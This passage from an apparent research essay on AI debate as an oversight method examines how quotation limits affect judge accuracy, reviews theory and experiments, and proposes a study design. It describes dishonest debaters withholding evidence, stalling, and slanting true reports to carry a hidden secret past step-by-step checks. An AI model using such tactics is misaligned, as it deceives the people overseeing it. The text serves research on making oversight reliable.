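In a three-round debate, the honest side can reveal what three of the people did. The judge still thinks the lamp is as likely to be on as off, because the fourth person could have changed the outcome. The dishonest side uses its three turns to reveal facts about the weather. The judge has now seen six true facts but knows no more about the lamp than at the start, although four facts about what the people did would have settled the question. Debaters who are free to choose their answers would both say ½, which is wrong whether the lamp is on or off. With a fourth round, the honest side could reveal what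 all four people did. Whether the limit is too tight depends on how much one side can reveal without the other's help, which can't be determined from the total both sides reveal.

Too few facts can also leave the judge confident and wrong. Suppose all four people pressed the switch, so the lamp is off, but the judge thought each had only a 5% chance of doing so. The judge initially thinks there is a 17% chance that the lamp is on. That estimate rises to 86% after the judge learns of the first press, falls to about 10% after the second, rises to 95% after the third and reaches 0% only after the fourth.

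Few questions about stories depend on parity, but many require several conditions to be true at once. Suppose the answer is "yes" exactly when five conditions hold, all five do, and the judge gives each an independent 50% chance. The judge starts out giving "yes" a 3% chance (1 in 32). After the honest side shows that three of the conditions hold, the judge is at 25% and would still choose "no", even though all three support "yes". The dishonest side only has to avoid mentioning the other two. The error is largest when each condition seems so improbable that the judge's belief in "yes" stays at 0 until the last one is shown. A claim that something never happens has the same structure, with one condition for every line of the story.

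The limit does less harm when each fact is independent evidence, because the judge can weigh the facts one by one. Kovařík and Carey show that both sides should use their strongest evidence, and that the remaining error depends on how much evidence each side has left over. Suppose the honest side has ten facts that each double the odds of the correct answer, and the dishonest side has two that each divide the odds by four. A judge who starts at even odds and sees all twelve facts ends at 64 to 1 for the correct answer. With a limit of two facts per side, the judge ends at 4 to 1 against it. A limit of four gives even odds, and a limit of five gives 2 to 1 in favour. A tight limit therefore favours a side with a few strong pieces of evidence over one with many weak pieces.

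The dishonest side can also stall. In another of the paper's constructions, it reveals a fact that seems to refute the correct answer, and the honest side has to use a turn to reveal a second fact that explains the first. In a harsher version, the honest side needs several turns to answer one objection. Mara's ambiguous sentence has a similar effect if the dishonest side needs 90 characters to quote it and the honest side needs 200 to put it in context.

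The model is harsher than a real debate in some ways. Its judge ignores that debaters may select facts strategically, whereas a person might wonder why one side keeps mentioning the weather. Its debaters also can't explain how the facts fit together. In a real debate, an honest debater could list all four people who pressed the switch, and the opponent would have to dispute a particular press. Kovařík and Carey consider such broader claims critical to the success of debate. Their results therefore apply more directly to quotes-only debates than to debates with arguments. The results show that a small budget can produce wrong answers, but they don't measure how often this happens.

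### True evidence with a slant

Debaters who have room to show the truth still choose which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this choice mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using debates with no hidden passage and no quote limit. One debater defends a claim about the result of a long computation by reporting, at each step, how likely the next digit is to be 1. The opponent can dispute a report, and the judge then tests that step.

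Suppose the first debater also wants to convey a secret unrelated to the question. It can shift all its reports slightly up or down, depending on the secret. Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts have almost no effect on who wins, but that the information they carry builds up over the rounds. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe using accurate evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

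The theorem shows that checking every statement and the final answer can miss a slant spread over many statements. The judge in this example still reaches the correct verdict, so the theorem is not evidence that selective quotation makes judges choose wrong answers. In a hidden-passage debate, verified quotes and a correct answer would likewise not guarantee that the judge has a fair picture of the story.

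Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge a whole series of reports that lean the same way. The judge can detect smaller shifts in a longer series, but has more to check. Holland and colleagues also prove that some shifts barely hurt the debater's chances. With the constants in their proofs, the check can't catch any of these shifts unless the series is longer than 256 rounds, and no debate about a short story lasts that long.

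### What went wrong in actual debates

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both read the sessions that human judges got wrong, then labelled the causes of each error. An error can have several labels, so the percentages don't add up to 100%.

| Cause | Wrong debates, human debaters | Wrong consultancies, human consultants | Wrong debates, model debaters | Wrong consultancies, model consultants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
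| Honest side used evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Correct answer difficult to demonstrate via quotes | No such label | No such label | 26% | 5% |
| Correct answer only implicit in the story | 4% | 8% | 14% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Does not apply | 52% | Does not apply | 74% |
| Judge missed a clear point or misread the session | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |

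Poor use of evidence is the most common cause in both sets of debates. Khan and colleagues report that the story often contained a quote that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the honest side didn't choose it. A larger budget would help such a debater only if the extra quotes happened to include that one.

The label closest to describing a quotation limit that is too tight is "difficult to demonstrate via quotes". It could cover answers that need more quotation than the debater had room for, but also answers that would be hard to establish however much the debater quoted, such as one about a change in a character's mood over the whole story.

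In consultancy, the main problem is that dishonest consultants deliberately withhold evidence. In the study by Khan and colleagues, they quoted passages that plausibly supported the wrong answer and avoided those that would disprove it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often didn't get it, and then had no good way to tell whether the consultant was hiding it or the story contained none. Raising the limit doesn't make a dishonest consultant more forthcoming, and it allows more misleading quotes.

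In the published debate about *The Cool War*, the honest side's poor choice of quotes could easily be mistaken for a lack of room. The judge gave the correct answer a probability of 30% after the opening statements, 60% after the second turns and 99% after the third. In its third turn, the honest side quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. Its quotes from the first and third turns total about 400 characters, too many for a single turn. But the lines about the Cubans' arrest and the invoice total only about 190, so the debater could have quoted both at the start. The judge was also partly responsible, having overlooked the mention of weapons in the first quote.

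### Why these figures don't prove starvation

The figures of 46% and 67% count cases in which the honest side left out useful evidence or chose poor quotes, whether or not it had room for better ones. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues could stop after any round, so some honest debaters may have been saving evidence for a later round that never happened. A researcher who knows how the debate ended can also spot better quotes more easily. Neither team labelled the debates that judges got right, so the analyses can't show whether honest debaters used evidence better in those debates.

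The 26% comes from few cases. Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were wrong 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, which implies just under 60 wrong debate judgments. About 15 of those had the label "difficult to demonstrate via quotes". Several judges saw each of the 47 questions, so two or three questions could account for all 15. Correcting all 15 with a larger limit would have raised debate accuracy by only about 3 percentage points (26% of 12%).

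### Better signs of starvation

The first check is whether the honest side used its whole budget on new evidence, and whether it did so more often in debates that judges got wrong. If it had plenty of characters left or repeated old quotes, a lack of room is less likely to explain the judges' errors. The check should also count turns in which too few characters remained to quote the next passage, as in the radio example.

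Debaters can help identify the cause. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked them to rate how strong the story's evidence was for each side and how effectively each side used it. A high rating for evidence and a low one for its use may point to a bad choice of quotes. The form has no question about whether the limit forced a debater to leave something out, but one would be very easy to add.

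The strongest sign that a limit is too tight is that judges make fewer errors when it is raised, especially on questions where the honest side could not fit the quotes it needed. To test for this, someone who has read each story first marks the shortest set of quotes that would establish the correct answer. Suppose this set exceeds the limit for 40 of 200 questions. Under the original limit, judges get 16 of those 40 wrong, along with 20 of the other 160. In new debates with twice the limit, they get 6 and 19 wrong. Ten of the eleven corrected errors are on questions where the needed quotes exceeded the original limit, which is good evidence that it was too tight. A similar rate of improvement in both groups would suggest another cause, such as leakage.

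Kovařík and Carey suggest another rule of thumb, that a debate is probably far from reliable if reversing the order in which debaters speak makes a large difference to their scores. In the lamp example, the judge's belief swings with each new fact, so the last speaker has a large advantage. With a language-model judge, the difference could have a simpler explanation. Khan and colleagues found that such judges sometimes change their choice when the two answers swap positions, so the experimenter has to rule this out too.

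### Giving the honest side more room

The table shows what several remedies would do in a two-round debate about who broke the radio, with a story of 30,000 characters.

| Rule | Most the judge can see | What it does for the honest side |
|---|---|---|
| 250 characters per turn | 1,000 (3.3%) | Shows both passages by the second turn |
| Unused characters carry forward | 1,000 (3.3%) | Leaves 140 characters in one piece for context |
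| One extension of 100 characters per debater | 1,200 (4.0%) | Can show the lines next to an existing quote |
| 360 characters per turn | 1,440 (4.8%) | Shows both passages in the opening statement |
| A third round | 1,500 (5.0%) | Adds 250 characters for context |

Extending a quote on request adds at most 200 characters here, and would let the judge read the lines around Mara's sentence and see that she is protecting the boy. It would not help the honest side show its second passage, which is many pages from the first. A dishonest debater may also extend a quote in whichever direction is harmless to their case. The software could prevent this by adding text on both sides, but the neighbouring line might then reveal the whole answer.

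Carrying unused characters forward doesn't raise the maximum exposure, but debaters will probably use more of what they have. The honest side still can't show both passages in its opening statement. The dishonest side could also save its 160 unused characters and quote 410 in the last turn, when the honest side may have no chance to reply. A 100-character cap on carrying forward would let the honest side keep all 70 of its unused characters while limiting the dishonest side to 350 in its last turn.

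Of these remedies, an extra round adds the most exposure, and it gives the dishonest side as much new room as the honest side. The dishonest side can use it to raise another objection, as in the stalling example. In tests with language-model judges, Khan and colleagues found that more rounds did not make debate more accurate. They suspect this was because the honest side chose its quotes poorly. In their survey of human judges, 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

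Michael and colleagues propose a narrower rule under which a judge who wants to stop after the first round, or immediately after changing sides, has to wait for another round. Stopping at one of these points contributed to 33% of the debates that judges got wrong in their study. In the radio example, the rule would guarantee that the judge sees both passages. It would add at most 500 characters to debates that would otherwise have ended too soon, without lengthening the others.

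The experimenter could also keep the limit and leave out every question for which the honest side needs to quote more than the limit allows. This lets the honest side quote what it needs without showing the judge more of the text, but it removes the questions whose answers depend on scattered evidence. The results would then provide little evidence about how debate works on complicated problems, which is what Irving and colleagues proposed it for.

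## What happens when the amount of evidence or text is changed

No published study seems to have changed the quote budget while keeping the questions, debaters, judges and length of argument the same. Comparing studies with different budgets is a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways. For example, debate helped judges in the study by Michael and colleagues but not in the one by Parrish and colleagues. Arnesen and colleagues note that the two studies also differed in the length of the debates, the judges' access to the story and their chance to ask questions.

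Several experiments vary how much evidence the judge sees or how much the debaters write. They suggest that the choice of evidence can matter more than the amount, but none can show which quote limit works best.

### Four pixels or six

In the handwritten-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest side defends the correct digit and the liar defends a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has seen four or six. They can't misreport a pixel and they write no arguments, so the number of pixels works like a quote budget in a quotes-only debate.

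The judge is a program trained to recognise digits from random pixels, with one version for four pixels and another for six. In the main form of the game, the liar names its digit before any pixels appear, and the judge compares only the two named digits. The researchers play this game once for each of the nine wrong digits and count the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeds. In a harder form, the liar names nothing in advance and wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit.

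| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% | 11.2 points |
| In debate, liar names no digit | 59.7% | 74.4% | 14.7 points |
| In debate, liar names its digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% | 3.7 points |

The judge was much more accurate with four pixels from a debate in which both sides named their digits at the start than with six random pixels (85.2% against 59.4%). Increasing the number of debate pixels from four to six helped most when the dishonest side did not have to name a digit, because the honest side then had to rule out nine digits with the same few pixels. Debates about QuALITY stories fix both answers at the start, so they are closer to the debates with named digits. A debate in which the dishonest side could change its answer would probably need a larger quote budget.

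The gain of 3.7 points looks small partly because fewer errors were left to correct. The extra pixels removed a quarter of the errors in that row and about a fifth of the errors with random pixels.

Some errors came from the kind of evidence allowed. Most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not point to an empty space where an 8 would have a line. Similarly, no single quote can show that something never happens in a story.

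The experiment tests only two amounts of evidence, and the judge and number of turns also differ between them. Pixels are also more alike than quotations, since one sentence can settle a question about a story but one pixel is rarely enough to identify a digit.

### A fixed number of image cells

A later version of the experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, divides each image into 36 cells and always shows the judge four. It therefore shows how accurate the judge can be with four cells, but not how a larger budget would change that. With four random cells, the judge recognises 60.6% of digits. When a program picks the four cells that make the judge most confident in a stronger classifier's answer, accuracy rises to 99.2%, which is at least as high as that of the stronger classifier, which sees the whole image.

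The same experiment suggests that a single random selection is too easy a baseline. With a judge trained only on random cells, debate was never more than 2.9% better than combining that judge's opinions on many random selections. Some of the large gain in the 2018 experiment may therefore have little to do with the contest between the debaters.

The number of turns also mattered, even when the total stayed at four cells. In one version, the researchers trained the judge on the debates, and the opponent only attacked the first debater's answer. The judge recognised 92.3% of digits when each side revealed two cells in a single turn, and 85.2% when the sides alternated one cell at a time over four turns. This may be partly because debaters considered fewer options at each turn in the four-turn version. A test of quote budgets should still keep the number of turns fixed.

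### One pixel and unlimited argument

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debate whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog. Debaters can write freely, but each can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. In informal games, the honest side usually won.

The single pixel works mainly as a threat. If one debater claims that a certain spot is green and the opponent knows it isn't, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win. An opponent who doesn't reveal it is in effect conceding that the claim is true. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar game with a hidden Wikipedia page and a limit of one word.

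If that worked, debaters could manage with a very small quote budget because they would rarely need to use it. But the researchers report no formal results, and a single word from a story seldom refutes a claim as clearly as the color of a pixel does.

### Text and medical records without arguments

Perez and colleagues compare only two amounts of hidden text, none and one sentence. On the RACE exam questions, a sentence chosen to support the right answer raised accuracy from 52.5% to 74.6%. The best estimate of accuracy for people who read the whole passage is 94.5%, so one sentence closed about half the gap (22.1 ÷ 42.0 = 53%).

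The 94.5% figure is too favourable to apply to a debate, where the judge would also see a sentence supporting the wrong answer. It also comes from earlier research with other readers.

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) uses the medical records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each record has 44 features describing the patient's condition. Two programs defend different treatments by taking turns to reveal features, and a model of a human judge decides which treatment the revealed features justify better. In the paper's illustration, each side reveals three features, so the judge sees 14% of the record.

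The researchers then trained a program to choose treatments, using the results of these debates. It performed about as well as a program trained with a judge that saw the full record, and its decisions were about as easy to justify. So a small selection can contain most of what a judge needs. However, this judge learned from preferences between treatments, and nobody knows for certain which treatment was correct. The debaters also couldn't explain their evidence, so the experiment can't show how much quotation an argument needs.

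### Longer arguments and more rounds

Khan and colleagues changed the amount of text in several tests, but never the amount of quotation by itself.

The comparison of 100-, 200- and 300-word arguments was a tournament over 291 questions between six debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Debaters with higher word targets won more often, but win rates don't measure how often the judge was right. If both sides wrote more, neither would have an advantage in length, so we can't tell from these results whether accuracy would rise or fall.

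Their fifth experiment with human judges compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Three rounds at the upper ends of those ranges contain 660 and 2,100 words, which would be 13% and 40% of a typical story if every word were new quotation. Judges' accuracy in non-interactive debates stayed between 86% and 92% in all the experiments of this series, so accuracy at the two lengths differed by at most about six points.

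Length may still have an effect. The experiment had 578 judgments on 32 questions. If these were spread evenly over both lengths and both formats, each condition had about 145 judgments, and chance could easily produce a seven-point difference between two conditions of that size. Judges may also value length for other reasons. In the survey before this experiment, 56% said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference.

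Debate still did better in the sixth experiment, which equalised the total length of the two formats, so its advantage probably didn't come only from longer transcripts. But transcripts of equal length can contain different amounts of quotation, and in the study by Michael and colleagues, consultants used a larger share of their text for quotes than debaters did.

Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies of one to six rounds on 400 questions, with language models as judges. At 150 words per turn, increasing the rounds from one to six raises the maximum exposure from 6% to 34%. Yet debate worked best after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high but did not improve with more rounds. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, fell significantly after the second round.

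In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds, mainly because consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. The researchers think repeated questioning made the judge less willing to go along with the consultant. If so, the improvement came from the questions rather than the additional text.

The paper's explanation for debate is that the dishonest side gains from extra rounds while the honest side misses the best quotes. This seems to conflict with another of the paper's analyses, in which GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of individual arguments moved in favour of the honest side in later rounds. However, those ratings used a placeholder sentence instead of the opponent's argument for that round, so they may miss the effect of what a real opponent would have written.

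### Why argument and quotation change together

A longer turn has room for more quotation, but also for more explanation, criticism and misleading prose. Suppose 100 extra words consist of 30 words of new quotation, which raise the judge's accuracy by five points, and 70 words of prose, which lower it by five. Accuracy would not change, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that more quotation is useless. This concern is realistic because Khan and colleagues' model judge did best with quotes alone.

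An extra round gives debaters a chance to reply as well as more text, and it may add less evidence than the word count suggests, since debaters often repeat quotes. Elasky and colleagues found that further turns did not help even in debates with no hidden text to quote. On their measure of judging, where 1 is perfect, debates with only opening statements scored 0.846 to 0.847, and full debates scored 0.833 to 0.847, across two sizes of judge and two sets of instructions. Khan and colleagues' finding that more rounds brought no improvement may therefore reflect what happens to arguments over extra rounds, regardless of how useful the extra quotes were.

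### A proposed test of quote budgets

The following design is a proposal. Its main requirement is a limit on the debaters' own words that is separate from the limit on quotes. Each turn may contain up to 500 characters of prose, not counting verified quotes, and only the quote limit changes.

For a 30,000-character story like Mara's and three fixed rounds, the budgets could be 0, 50, 150, 450 and 1,350 characters per turn. The judge could then see at most 0%, 1%, 3%, 9% or 27% of the story. In a sixth condition, the judge can read the full story alongside the debate. Tripling the budget at each step from 50 to 1,350 covers a wide range with few conditions.

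The experimenter should use the same questions, debating model, judges and instructions throughout, changing only the number of characters allowed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly uses the same debater in every experiment, so that the gap in ability between debater and judge varies only with the judge.

Debaters should write new debates for each budget, because they would choose different evidence for 50 characters than for 450. Software should enforce both limits and block unmarked copying from the story.

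As in the five-judge test, a language model can judge the same question under every budget, but a person can judge each story only once, so the experimenter should rotate the budgets among people. One person might judge the question about Mara with a 50-character budget and the next story with a 450-character budget, while another does the reverse.

The program should record exposure and each side's utilisation for every debate. If debaters with 1,350 characters per turn use only 300, the results do not test 27% exposure. The main comparison should still be between the assigned budgets, because debaters may quote more when a story offers more evidence. Debates with high actual exposure may therefore be easier for reasons unrelated to the budget.

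### What the accuracy curves would look like

The experimenter also needs quotes-only judges at every budget. The table shows three invented sets of results. Each cell gives the accuracy of judges who see the whole debate, followed by that of quotes-only judges.

| Quote budget per turn | Leakage | Starvation | Usable middle range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 characters | 58% / 50% | 58% / 50% | 58% / 50% |
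| 50 characters | 74% / 74% | 54% / 50% | 66% / 54% |
| 150 characters | 82% / 82% | 56% / 52% | 79% / 60% |
| 450 characters | 84% / 84% | 68% / 62% | 83% / 72% |
| 1,350 characters | 86% / 86% | 83% / 80% | 85% / 83% |
| Full text | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% |

With leakage, accuracy rises steeply at the smallest budgets, and the quotes-only judges do as well as those who also read the arguments.

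With starvation, accuracy stays low until the honest side has room for the evidence it needs. Accuracy can even fall below the result without quotes, as it does here at 50 characters, because a short misleading quote fits and its context does not. On a single question, accuracy might jump suddenly once the last necessary fact fits, as in the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey. But an average over many questions would rise more gradually because each needs a different amount of evidence.

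In this example, the usable middle range is 150 to 450 characters. In that range, debate has almost reached the highest accuracy it achieves without the full text, while judges who see only quotes are still well behind. The arguments add 19 points of accuracy at 150 characters but only two at 1,350, so a 1,350-character limit would be a poor choice for testing whether argument helps.

The debate curve alone can be misleading, because accuracy can rise steadily even when argument doesn't clearly help at any budget. For example, if half the questions leak and the other half suffer from starvation, debate accuracy at the five limited budgets averages 58%, 64%, 69%, 76% and 84.5%, but quotes-only judges are never more than three points behind once debaters can quote. To separate the two groups, the experimenter can mark in advance how much quotation each question needs and then plot separate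 curves for questions with short and long evidence.

If accuracy barely changes with the quotation budget, the debaters may have ignored the extra allowance, or the judges may already have known the stories. The experimenter should check how much of the budget the debaters used and how the naive judges scored before deciding that quotation is unimportant.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose the experimenter wants to be able to distinguish 84% accuracy from 74%, the difference between human debate and human consultancy in the New York University study. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The approximate number of independent judgments for each budget is:

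Judgments per budget = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) ÷ (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 256

The 1.96 stands for the significance level. The 0.84 beside it stands for 80% power and matches the accuracy of 84% only by coincidence.

By the same approximation, a study the size of Michael and colleagues', with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, would detect a true difference of this size less than half the time. Smaller differences require many more judgments, about 940 per budget to distinguish 84% from 79%.

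Six budgets with 256 judgments each require 1,536 judgments of full debates. Adding quotes-only judges at every budget doubles the total to 3,072. This is a lot of work but not unrealistic, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments in all.

Finding enough questions may be harder. Khan's team had only 200 that met its standards for human judges, partly because it used each story only once. Several people can judge the same question, but their judgments are not fully independent because a difficult question tends to mislead all of them. The number of judgments has to grow accordingly:

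Judgments needed = 256 × [1 + (judgments per question − 1) × correlation]

If the correlation between judgments of the same question is 0.2, collecting five judgments per question raises the requirement from 256 judgments to about 461. Collecting two per question raises it to about 307, so 200 questions with two judgments each would be enough. Twelve people could cover all six budgets if each judged every question once, although that is a lot of reading per person.

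Experiments with model judges may need fewer questions because the experimenter can compare a judge's answers to the same question at two budgets. Suppose a larger budget changes the judge's answer from wrong to right on 15% of questions and from right to wrong on 5%. About 155 questions are then enough to detect the ten-point gain in accuracy.

Six budgets allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and testing all of them makes a false positive likely. The experimenter should instead choose a few comparisons beforehand, such as 0 against 150 characters, 150 against 450, and 450 against the full text. A standard correction for three comparisons raises the requirement from 256 to about 342 independent judgments per budget. The budget with the best results may have done well partly by luck, so the experimenter should test it again on questions that weren't used to choose it.
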